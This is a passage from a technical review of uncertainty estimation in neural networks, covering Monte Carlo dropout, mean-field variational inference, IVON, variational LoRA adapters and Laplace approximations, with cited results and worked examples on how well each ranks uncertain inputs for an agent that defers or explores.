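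The learned dropout rates do fall with more data, though unevenly. On noisy points from a straight line, a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units learned rates near 0.5 from 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 from 10,000, and its epistemic uncertainty also fell. In the linear unit with fixed weights, p/(1 − p) would have to fall a thousandfold over that range to match the 1/n decline of an exact posterior. The comparison is rough because this network could also reduce its spread by adjusting its weights, of which it had about two million. On handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers went to zero with more data, while those in the later layers changed little. As an agent learned to balance a pendulum on a cart, its rates and uncertainty both fell, and it matched the reward of an earlier version with a hand-picked rate.

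Learning the dropout rate also helps some agents make better decisions. In *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, Collier and Urdiales Llorens (2018) used Thompson sampling to decide which mushrooms to eat. The total shortfall against a perfect player was 252 with learned rates and 658 with a fixed one. The gap was smaller on their other task, where the shortfall was 1,258 with learned rates and 1,536 with a fixed one.

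The lemma is a sound objection to dropout with a fixed rate, which is still common, but a much weaker one to Concrete Dropout. Osband and colleagues concede that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but note that this doesn't guarantee how fast the spread converges or how close it is to the exact posterior. On nine regression datasets, Concrete Dropout had an average rank of 3.56 among four methods on test likelihood, behind ordinary dropout at 2.56. A final refit of the noise level improved its average rank to 2.44.

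### Masks that ignore the evidence

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that the dropout distribution is the wrong kind of distribution to be a posterior, because with P weights that can each be kept or dropped, it consists of 2^P separate points. In their example, a regression on 10 fixed curves, the exact posterior is a multivariate Gaussian. Dropout instead puts all its probability on 1,024 functions, none of which is the true one, and its divergence from the exact posterior is infinite. Several Gaussian approximations had divergences between about 0.8 and 4.2.

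The zero probability is less serious than it sounds, since an ensemble of five networks also puts all its probability on a few points and can still predict well. The location of dropout's points is a more serious problem. Each point is the same learned weight vector with different entries set to zero, and the probability of each combination of zeros does not depend on the data. In the linear unit at p = 0.5, a quarter of the passes drop both inputs and output 0, even if a million observations have established that the answer is 2.

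Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore read the method as a crude approximation to a different Bayesian model, in which each weight has an on-off switch with a prior probability of being on. Dropout finds a single best value for each weight but draws the switches from their prior, without using the data to update it. This also explains the duplication lemma, since data that don't affect the switches can't reduce uncertainty about them. Concrete Dropout partly fixes this by fitting the switch probability to the data, but all the units in a layer share one probability, and the switches remain independent of each other.

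### Gaps in the data

In early experiments across ten regression datasets, Gal and Ghahramani found that dropout had better test likelihoods than two specialised Bayesian approximations. But they split each dataset at random, so the test inputs resembled the training inputs. An agent deciding whether to ask for help also needs to notice inputs that differ from its training data.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared a dropout network with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled using a self-tuning form of HMC. They generated data from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, and left out every training point between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with noise of 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of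 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

Both Bayesian benchmarks gave wider 95 percent intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's interval had nearly the same width everywhere, and in places it was narrower where there were no data. More noise widened it, but no more in the gap than elsewhere. The same happened with two-dimensional inputs and a hole in the training region. The dropout network needed 10,000 examples to fit the training data as well as the Gaussian process did with 500. It then made large errors inside the hole, but its variance did not rise there.

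This failure is worse for an agent than a spread of the wrong size. Multiplying every variance by a constant can correct the size, but it doesn't change the ranking, so the inputs in the gap still wouldn't rank as the most uncertain. An agent that defers on its most uncertain inputs would handle those cases itself, and a pessimistic agent would assign them no extra risk.

The experiment is small, and Djupskås and colleagues say more tests are needed before anyone rejects the method outright. They used only one dropout rate, and the two networks had different types of hidden unit, which affects extrapolation. On the carbon dioxide data, Gal and Ghahramani found that dropout uncertainty grew far from the data with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) but stayed bounded with tanh units. Djupskås and colleagues used ReLU units and still got a flat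 spread. Growth far outside the data is weak evidence that dropout detects ignorance, since in the linear unit the spread grows with the size of the input wherever the data lie. A gap in the middle of the data is a harder test, and a theorem rules out the right behaviour there for dropout networks with one hidden layer.

Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts made the uncertainty rise in the gap, as it should. The result looked even more like the Bayesian benchmarks when the networks were trained without dropout, which suggests that the improvement came from the different starts.

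### What each decision costs

Monte Carlo dropout takes less training and memory than a deep ensemble because it trains and stores only one network. Prediction usually takes more computation, because each decision requires N passes and N is usually larger than the number of networks in an ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots and considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from 10 passes has a standard error of about 47 percent, compared with about 14 percent for 100 passes. With few passes, sampling error can therefore reverse the ranking of two cases with similar uncertainty.

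The agent can run the passes in parallel if it has the hardware, which avoids extra delay but doesn't reduce the computation. Placing dropout only in the last layers does reduce it, because the earlier layers give the same result on every pass and need computing only once. A Thompson sampling agent needs only one mask per decision. An agent that combines five dropout networks to get sensible uncertainty where its data has gaps must train all five, and at 10 passes each it makes 50 passes per decision.

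## Variational inference and why its variance is often too small

Ordinary dropout is a kind of variational inference, but unlike most kinds, it doesn't learn how much the weights vary. Methods that do learn this usually use an approximation q(w) with a separate bell curve for each weight, and training brings q(w) as close to the posterior p(w) as it can. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log q(w) − log p(w) over weights drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

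### The evidence lower bound

Nobody can compute the divergence from the posterior directly, because it contains the unknown term p(D), also known as the evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way round this. Writing the posterior as p(D | w) p(w) / p(D) inside the divergence and rearranging gives

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D))

where E_q means an average over weights drawn from q. The left-hand side is the same for every q, so raising the sum of the first two terms on the right lowers the last term, the divergence from the posterior, by the same amount. That divergence is never negative, so the first two terms add up to at most log p(D). Hence their name, the evidence lower bound or ELBO.

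The expected log-likelihood, E_q[log p(D | w)], measures how well networks drawn from q fit the training data. Maximising it alone would usually shrink q to the single best setting of the weights. The KL term penalises q for moving away from the prior, and it becomes infinite if any weight's variance goes to zero. For a weight with a standard normal prior and a normal q with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The penalty is zero if q matches the prior and about 2.3 nats if q has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so that change is worthwhile only if it improves the expected log-likelihood by more than 2.3 nats. The expected log-likelihood is a sum over examples and the penalty is not, so q generally narrows as data accumulate.

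### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, made this practical with a method called Bayes by Backprop. Each weight gets a mean μ and a number ρ that sets its standard deviation, σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which is always positive. The network therefore has twice as many parameters to train.

Training needs the slope of an average over random draws with respect to the parameters that control the draws. The method gets this by drawing a number ε from a standard bell curve for each weight and setting w = μ + σε. The randomness now comes from ε, which doesn't depend on μ or σ, so ordinary calculus applies to the rest. Each update runs as follows:

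1. Draw ε for every weight and compute w = μ + σε.
2. Run the network with weights w and compute the loss log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w).
3. Use backpropagation, the standard way of computing slopes in a network, to find how the loss changes with each w.
4. Use that slope to adjust μ, and the same slope multiplied by ε to adjust σ, with a small correction in each case because q itself depends on μ and σ.

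If the data fit gets worse on both sides of μ, the slope and ε tend to have the same sign, and the update makes σ smaller. The log q(w) term in the loss pushes σ up, and training settles where the two effects balance.

The original version needed a lot of tuning. Training works through the data in small batches, and Blundell and colleagues got good results by applying about half of the KL penalty to the first batch of each pass, a quarter to the second and so on. They also tried adjusting the prior during training, but results got worse because the prior quickly adapted to the network's poor initial weights. The finished method performed about as well as dropout on handwritten digits.

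### Two correlated weights

Bayes by Backprop normally uses a mean-field approximation, so its q can't represent correlations between weights. A linear unit with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how this affects the variance. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1.9 and the agent sees only inputs of the form (1, −1). The agent then learns about the difference between the two weights but nothing about their sum. After enough of these inputs, each weight has a posterior variance of 1, and the correlation between the weights is 0.9.

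For a Gaussian posterior, the divergence depends on the mean-field variances s₁ and s₂ only through

½(Λ₁₁s₁ − ln s₁ + Λ₂₂s₂ − ln s₂)

where Λ is the inverse of the posterior covariance matrix. The minimum is at s₁ = 1/Λ₁₁, which here is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and s₂ is the same. This is the variance that one weight would have if the agent already knew the other. The variance of the unit's output is then:

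| Input | Before any data | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| (1, −1) | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

At (1, 1), the mean-field variance is a tenth of its starting value, although the agent has seen nothing relevant to that input. At (1, −1), where all the data are, the variance is almost twice what it should be. So the variance can be too small for every weight and still be too large for some predictions. The agent gives both inputs the same score, so it has no reason to refer (1, 1) to a person before (1, −1), and rescaling the scores would leave them equal.

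The weights' variances shrink because variational inference minimises KL(q ‖ p), which averages over draws from q and so heavily penalises q for covering settings that are very unlikely under the posterior. A narrow q avoids those settings. Minimising the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), would give each weight its correct variance of 1, but the output variance would then be 2 for both inputs, so the agent still couldn't rank them.

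### The gap between two clusters

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a similar problem affects every network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the training data form two clusters with a gap between them, an agent should be more uncertain in the gap than at either cluster. Consider a line that runs across the gap, with one end in each cluster. With a mean-field Gaussian, the variance at a point in the gap is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. This holds if the line passes through the origin and the point is nearer to the origin than both ends are. It also holds if the line crosses, at a right angle, the plane where one input is zero, and the point is nearer to that plane than both ends are. With dropout on the hidden units only, the variance in the gap is at most the larger of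 the two end values, on any line. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, the limits are 0.02 for mean-field and 0.01 for dropout.

The dropout proof is short. Take the first layer's weights as fixed, so that each hidden unit i outputs ReLU(aᵢ(x)), where aᵢ is a linear function of the input x plus a constant. If the output weights wᵢ and the output bias b are independent, the variance of the network's output is

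Σ Var(wᵢ) ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

Each squared ReLU is zero up to some point and curves upward after it. A sum of such curves can't have a hump between two low points. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, and those could produce a hump. In the mean-field case the first layer's weights vary too, which adds a term that can have a hump, but the hump is too small to break the bound.

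The theorems depend only on the family of distributions, so they still hold with a better optimiser or prior. They would matter less if exact inference also gave low variance in the gap, as it does in linear regression. To check this, Foong and colleagues ran HMC on a network of 50 hidden units with two clusters of training data. They also computed the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process. The two results were almost indistinguishable, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave as little uncertainty in the gap as near the data.

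The restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that some mean-field Gaussian can then match any continuous mean function g(x) and any continuous variance function h(x) as closely as one likes. In their construction, the earlier layers are nearly deterministic and compute both g(x) and √h(x). A final weight with mean 0 and variance 1 multiplies √h(x), so the output has mean g(x) and variance h(x). An agent using Thompson sampling would get little from this solution, because all the uncertainty comes from one random weight. Each sampled network would be above g(x) everywhere or below it everywhere, whatever the exact posterior implied about different inputs. A similar proof works for dropout, but only if the inputs are never dropped.

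Training may not find a good approximation even when one exists. Foong and colleagues compared networks of increasing depth with the matching Gaussian process at 300 points along the line between the clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout often gave a standard deviation about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters, as in the two-weight example, and extra depth didn't help. In another test, they started training from a q that already had the right variance in the gap, but maximising the ELBO removed that variance. The objective is therefore at least partly responsible for the underestimate.

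They also let each method choose its own training data. The task was to predict a quantity in a naval propulsion dataset with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Each model started with 5 random examples and 50 times added the one with the highest predicted variance. The table gives test errors, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1:

| | One hidden layer, highest variance | One hidden layer, random choice | Four hidden layers, highest variance | Four hidden layers, random choice |
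|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by variance uses only their ranking, so these failures are not just due to the variances being too small overall. The one-layer mean-field network never chose an example from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, and its choices were far worse than random ones. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had already seen such methods fail on it, so the table shows how bad the problem can be, but not how common it is.

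### Whether depth makes up for missing correlations

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, accept these theorems for one hidden layer but deny that the mean-field approximation is a serious restriction in deep networks. They argue mainly that multiplying independent weights produces correlated ones. In the two-weight example, we can replace the linear unit with a small two-layer network. Weights u₁ and u₂ connect the inputs to one hidden unit, and a weight a connects that unit to the output, so the effective weights are au₁ and au₂. If a has mean 0 and variance 0.9, and u₁ and u₂ each have mean 1 and variance 1/9, the effective weights have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, even though u₁, u₂ and a are independent. The output variances are then 3.8 and 0.2, as they should be.

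Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in linear networks with many outputs, three layers of independent weights can produce a correlation between any two effective weights. They extend part of this result to nonlinear networks. They also show that two wide enough hidden layers can match the whole posterior predictive at each input, not only its mean and variance. But they warn that the matching q may have a very low ELBO, in which case training wouldn't choose it.

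Their evidence that real posteriors suit the approximation comes partly from HMC, which they used to sample networks of about 1,000 weights at several depths. They fitted two Gaussians to a single mode, one with correlations and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but hardly worse in deeper ones. They also compared published results for methods with and without correlations on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Accuracy hardly differed. They describe the differences in calibration as marginal too, but for one network the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) was 0.046 without correlations and 0.020 with them.

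Foong and colleagues reply that these tests differ from theirs. A Gaussian can be close to the samples in weight space and score well on familiar images while still giving the wrong variance in a gap in the training data. That answer is convincing for an agent that has to notice unfamiliar inputs, since Farquhar and colleagues never examined gaps. It is less convincing for large image classifiers, because Foong and colleagues studied only small regression problems.

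### Very wide networks can ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that as a network gets wider, the predictions of its best mean-field posterior (the one with the highest ELBO) converge to those of the prior. The exact posterior's predictions still depend on the data. Wide networks are therefore not safe for mean-field inference, even if width makes a good mean-field approximation possible.

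The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth, with a fixed dataset and Gaussian noise of constant size. Every weight has a standard normal prior, and each hidden layer's contribution is divided by √M, where M is the width, to keep the outputs at a sensible scale. The activation function must be odd, so flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output, and its slope must be bounded. Tanh meets both conditions, and a more general version of the theorem covers the sigmoid.

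The proof starts from the fact that the KL penalty is zero when q equals the prior. The penalty for the best q therefore can't exceed its improvement in fit over the prior, and for a fixed dataset that improvement has an upper bound that doesn't depend on width. The penalty includes half the square of every weight's mean, so the sum of the squared means is also bounded, however many weights there are. With one hidden layer and an odd activation, the average output is zero unless the means in both layers move away from zero. With M hidden units, the bound on the means limits the total shift in the output to an amount proportional to 1/√M. In a wide enough network, even the best q can barely change the prediction, so moving q away from the prior improves the objective very little.

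ReLU networks can avoid this because a ReLU unit has a positive average output under the prior. Shifting each output weight by 1/√M is therefore enough to change the prediction, for a total penalty of only half a nat at any width. Coker and colleagues use this to build a dataset that a very wide ReLU network does fit. On other data, some ReLU networks moved towards the prior and others didn't, but the fit got worse with width on every dataset they tried.

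They acknowledge that their numerical bounds are too loose to apply at ordinary widths, but the effect appeared at much smaller widths than the bounds require. With two training points at −1 and +1 and a tanh network more than 1,000 units wide, the average prediction stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's value of zero. An agent relying on such a network would be as uncertain about familiar inputs as it was before training. An agent that used this uncertainty to decide when to defer would have no useful ranking of inputs, and one that used it to explore would keep trying actions whose results it had already seen. Coker and colleagues suggest that the common practice of giving the KL term less weight may work by undoing the effect.

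### Variational training at scale

For years, direct variational training also failed on large networks because it was slow and unstable. Bayes by Backprop adjusts means and standard deviations by ordinary gradient steps, which ignore how much each step changes the distribution. Moving a mean by 0.1 changes the distribution a great deal if the standard deviation is 0.01, but hardly at all if it is 10. Natural-gradient methods take this into account. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) developed one, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. It takes about as long as Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks.

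At each step IVON draws weights θ from q, which has mean m and standard deviation σ, and computes the slope of the loss there. It multiplies this slope by (θ − m)/σ² to estimate the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends around m. (In a bowl with curvature c, the slope at distance d from the bottom is cd, and d² averages σ², so the product averages c.) IVON keeps a running average h of these estimates, with a correction that stops it from becoming negative. It then moves m by the smoothed slope divided by h + δ, where δ is the weight decay, and sets

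σ² = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

with λ normally equal to the number of training examples. Adam already keeps a similar running average for every weight, which is why the extra cost is small.

IVON trained a language model with 773 million weights and the same design as GPT-2 from scratch. Its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW, a common version of Adam. Shen and colleagues also compared methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

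| | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 90.0 | 0.589 | 0.074 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9 | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON runs combined | 94.4 | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Lower is better in the last two columns. A single IVON run beats the other single networks, but a deep ensemble still has better accuracy and likelihood. Detecting unfamiliar images is closer to what a deferring agent needs, and there IVON's gain was modest. When Shen and colleagues mixed in photographs of house numbers, IVON ranked an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.0 percent for Bayes by Backprop and 86.7 percent for a plain network.

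IVON improves the search but still uses a mean-field Gaussian. In the two-weight example it would settle on a variance of 0.19, just as Bayes by Backprop would. Shen and colleagues show one plot in which IVON gives high uncertainty in a gap, but this is weak evidence against Foong and colleagues' experiments. The theorem also applies to IVON if the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. IVON's stability is also disputed. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network of just 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings.

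### Adapters for language models

Recent variational work on language models mostly keeps the original weights fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix, adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, and trains only those two. A distribution over A and B needs far fewer parameters than one over the whole model. BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to A alone. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, trained both matrices with IVON and reported better accuracy and calibration than with AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights.

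In their follow-up, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 3 billion weights to six question-answering datasets and averaged predictions over 10 draws. IVON averaged 80.7 percent accuracy, compared with 79.5 for AdamW and 78.4 for BLoB. Its calibration error was 10.1 percent, well below AdamW's 18.7 but nearly twice BLoB's 5.4. An agent with a fixed confidence threshold might be better off with BLoB, despite its lower accuracy.

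Gains on these datasets may be weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's confidence with a single number, often did about as well on the usual calibration tests. Temperature scaling uses no distribution over weights, so it can't measure disagreement between plausible models. The tests also leave adapters little to learn. On one popular set of science questions, adaptation raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 percent. Samplawski and colleagues therefore added harder tasks, including a logic task where adaptation raised accuracy from 38.7 to 84.2 percent.

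Getting the spread of predictions also takes several passes through a very large model for each answer. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, avoid most of this work by keeping a distribution over the last layer only. *BaLoRA* (2026) lets the size of the noise in the adapter matrix A depend on the input, and users can merge the average adapter into the model to make predictions with no extra computation. An agent that did this would get a single prediction with no spread, and so would have no epistemic score.

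IVON's draws can also drive exploration, as in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), which trains language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and uses λ to control how widely the model explores. If the curvature stays the same, quadrupling λ halves every standard deviation. A user who tunes λ for the best exploration therefore sets the scale of the uncertainty by hand, so a pessimistic agent couldn't rely on the same draws for its worst plausible case.

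## Laplace approximations of a network that is already trained

A Laplace approximation turns a trained network into a Bayesian one without training it again. It places a Gaussian over the weights, centred on their trained values, with a width set by the curvature of the loss around them. The idea goes back to Laplace in the 18th century. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) used it to put error bars on the weights and outputs of neural networks.

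Let L(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w), which is the training loss summed over all examples plus the weight-decay penalty. Up to a constant, this is the negative log posterior, and the MAP estimate ŵ is its lowest point. A second-order expansion around ŵ gives

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L at ŵ. There is no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), so under this expansion it is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance

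Σ = H⁻¹

The weights vary more in directions where the loss curves less. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a variance of 0.01.

If every weight has a Gaussian prior with precision λ, meaning variance 1/λ, then H is the curvature of the data term plus λ on the diagonal. For the linear unit with two correlated weights, the log posterior is exactly quadratic, so the approximation gives the correct output variances of 3.8 at (1, 1) and 0.2 at (1, −1). A deep network's log posterior is not quadratic, so *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) treats the Gaussian as a practical local estimate around one solution.

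### Making the curvature affordable

For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, H can also have negative curvature in some directions. The Gaussian would then need a negative variance in those directions, which is impossible.

Most implementations therefore replace the data part of H with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix:

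G = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ)

The Jacobian J(x) contains the slope of each network output with respect to each weight. Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs on example n. It equals 1 divided by the noise variance for squared error, and p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no classifier that predicts probability p. The exact Hessian has a second term, which multiplies the errors on the training data by the network's second derivatives. Dropping that term ensures that the curvature is never negative, and changes nothing if the network fits every example perfectly or if its outputs are linear in the weights.

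This formula can give a very confident classifier a very wide Gaussian. An example with a predicted probability of 0.99 contributes a factor of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for one with a predicted probability of 0.5. If the network assigns probabilities near 0 or 1 throughout its training set, the curvature can be so small that the Gaussian stays nearly as wide as the prior.

G is as large as H, so it needs simplifying too. The crudest way is to keep only its diagonal, which stores one number per weight but loses all the correlations between weights. In the two-weight example, this diagonal approximation gives both inputs the same variance, as mean-field variational inference does.

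The Kronecker-factored form keeps correlations within each layer and drops those between layers. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, it builds the large matrix of correlations from two small ones: an n by n matrix of how the layer's inputs vary together, and an m by m matrix of how the slopes at its outputs vary together. This assumes that the inputs and the slopes are independent. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it takes two million numbers instead of a trillion. Ritter, Botev and Barber brought this form to Laplace approximations in 2018. In *Laplace Redux* (2021), Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues found it a good compromise between accuracy and speed, while the diagonal form did significantly worse.

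A last-layer Laplace approximation fixes all the earlier weights and puts a Gaussian only on the final layer. If φ(x) is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute, the output is wᵀφ(x) and its variance is φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x). The output is linear in w, so the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the exact Hessian. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls last-layer variants the most practical. Correlations between the weights still matter, because with a diagonal Σ and one hidden layer of ReLU units, the variance can't rise in a gap between two clusters of data, for the same reason as with dropout.

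### Why sampled weights predict badly

The obvious way to use the Gaussian, drawing weights from it and averaging the network's predictions over the draws, can greatly reduce accuracy. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) reports that it reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 80.9 percent to 21.7 percent, where guessing gives 10 percent.

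Immer and colleagues showed how the Laplace approximation can fail in a network with two weights, whose output is 5 tanh(wx + b). The labels switch from 0 to 1 as x increases, so w should be positive. When they sampled the exact posterior with HMC, they found essentially no probability on negative values of w. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric around the MAP estimate, so it extends below zero, and any network drawn with a negative w predicts the labels the wrong way round. In further tests, sampled predictions got worse as networks got deeper.

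The repair is to stop running the original network with the sampled weights and use its linear approximation around ŵ:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

This is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x. Immer and colleagues justify it by pointing out that the Gauss-Newton matrix already assumes a network that is linear in its weights. The Gaussian is therefore an approximate posterior for the linearised model, so predictions should come from that model too. With the same Gaussian, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 81.4 percent:

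| | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | House numbers ranked as more uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 80.9 | 0.066 | 79.2 |
| Sampled networks | 21.7 | 0.095 | 68.9 |
| Sampled networks, damped | 80.8 | 0.052 | 78.3 |
| Linearised | 81.4 | 0.084 | 84.3 |
| Linearised, Gaussian process form | 81.0 | 0.017 | 82.0 |

The last column gives the chance that a photograph of a house number scores as more uncertain than a CIFAR-10 photograph. The classifier was not trained on house numbers. Linearising restored accuracy and improved this ranking, but calibration on CIFAR-10 photographs was worse than the plain network's.

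Ritter and colleagues used the damped version, which adds √λ to the diagonal of both Kronecker factors. Multiplying the factors then produces curvature beyond the intended λ. Immer and colleagues think this is why the damped version predicts well, since the extra curvature shrinks the Gaussian enough to keep most draws close to ŵ. The Gaussian process form describes the same linearised model through correlations between training examples instead of between weights. It needed only 3,200 of the training images, and its better calibration may come from using the full covariance.

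Sampling can rank inputs better by uncertainty even when it makes predictions less accurate. On pictures of clothing, it reduced accuracy from 91.4 to 84.4 percent, but the chance of ranking a handwritten digit as more uncertain than a piece of clothing rose from 86.4 to 94.5 percent. An agent could therefore use the plain network for its predictions and the sampled predictions to decide which inputs to refer.

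The linearised model also gives the variance of an output directly:

Var f(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

The formula involves no random draws, so sampling error can't reverse the ranking of two cases, as it can with a few dropout passes. The covariance between the outputs for two inputs is J(x) Σ J(x′)ᵀ, so the model also makes joint predictions. A Thompson sampling agent can draw w once and use f_lin with that w for every action it considers.

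Calculating a Jacobian for every input takes a lot of compute in a large network, except in last-layer Laplace, where the Jacobian is just the vector of features. The linear approximation can also be poor far from the training data, as *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

### Confidence far from the data

A yes-or-no classifier converts its output, the logit, into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)). If the logit is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the average probability has no exact formula. The probit approximation replaces the sigmoid with a similar curve whose average is known, which gives

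p ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

If the logit has a mean of 4 and a variance of 10, the square root is 2.22 and the confidence is 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the plain network. The formula shrinks the logit without changing its sign, so the classifier's decisions stay the same.

Now suppose an input moves away from the data, so that the mean and the standard deviation of its logit grow in proportion:

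| Mean | Standard deviation | Plain network | With Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.16 | 0.982 | 0.858 |
| 8 | 6.32 | 0.9997 | 0.876 |
| 40 | 31.6 | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Limit | | 1 | 0.883 |

Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input, so its logit usually grows in proportion to distance and, without the Laplace approximation, its confidence tends to 1. Under the approximation's Gaussian over the weights, the logit's standard deviation grows at the same rate, so the ratio of the logit to its standard deviation approaches a constant.

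Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, turned this into a theorem. For last-layer Laplace on a two-class problem, the confidence in the limit is at most

sigmoid( ‖ŵ‖ / √(πs/8) )

where ‖ŵ‖ is the length of the vector of last-layer weights and s is the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction. They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the layers, and both bounds use the probit approximation.

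The bound is always below 1 but may be very close to it. If ‖ŵ‖ is 1 and s is 0.01, it is above 0.999999. It also applies only to a limit, so it gives no guarantee for an unfamiliar scan with ordinary pixel values or for a gap in the middle of the data. In the table, confidence rises with distance, from 0.858 to 0.883, so an agent that refers the cases with the lowest confidence would refer the nearer input before the farther. Mutual information also rises, from about 0.2 to about 0.3 nats, so ranking by highest mutual information would put the inputs in the right order.

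The theorem's prediction held in experiments with two classes, but not always with more. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a classifier on two of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on random noise scaled up a hundredfold. Its average confidence on the noise was 98.9 percent without Laplace and 50.6 percent with last-layer Laplace. On ten classes of handwritten digits, with noise scaled up 2,000 times, confidence was still 99.9 percent with last-layer Laplace, but 55.6 percent with a Kronecker-factored Gaussian over all the layers. Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the prior variance partly by how uncertain the classifier was on unscaled random noise, which makes the good results on scaled noise less surprising.

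Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig later proposed a fix in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They add a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance from it. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, so the predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes.

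### Choosing the prior precision

In directions that the data do not constrain, the variance is 1/λ, so the prior precision determines the size of the uncertainty where an agent most needs to know it. In the two-weight example, doubling λ halves the output variance at (1, 1), from 3.8 to 1.9, but only reduces it from 0.20 to 0.19 at (1, −1). A deferring agent would still refer (1, 1) first, but a pessimistic agent might change its decision.

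The Laplace approximation offers a way of choosing λ from the training data alone, because it also gives an estimate of the evidence p(D):

log p(D) ≈ −L(ŵ) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

Here P is the number of weights and L includes the prior's normalising constant. The user picks the λ that makes this largest. For one trained weight ŵ with curvature h from the data, the terms that depend on λ are

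−½λŵ² + ½ log λ − ½ log(h + λ)

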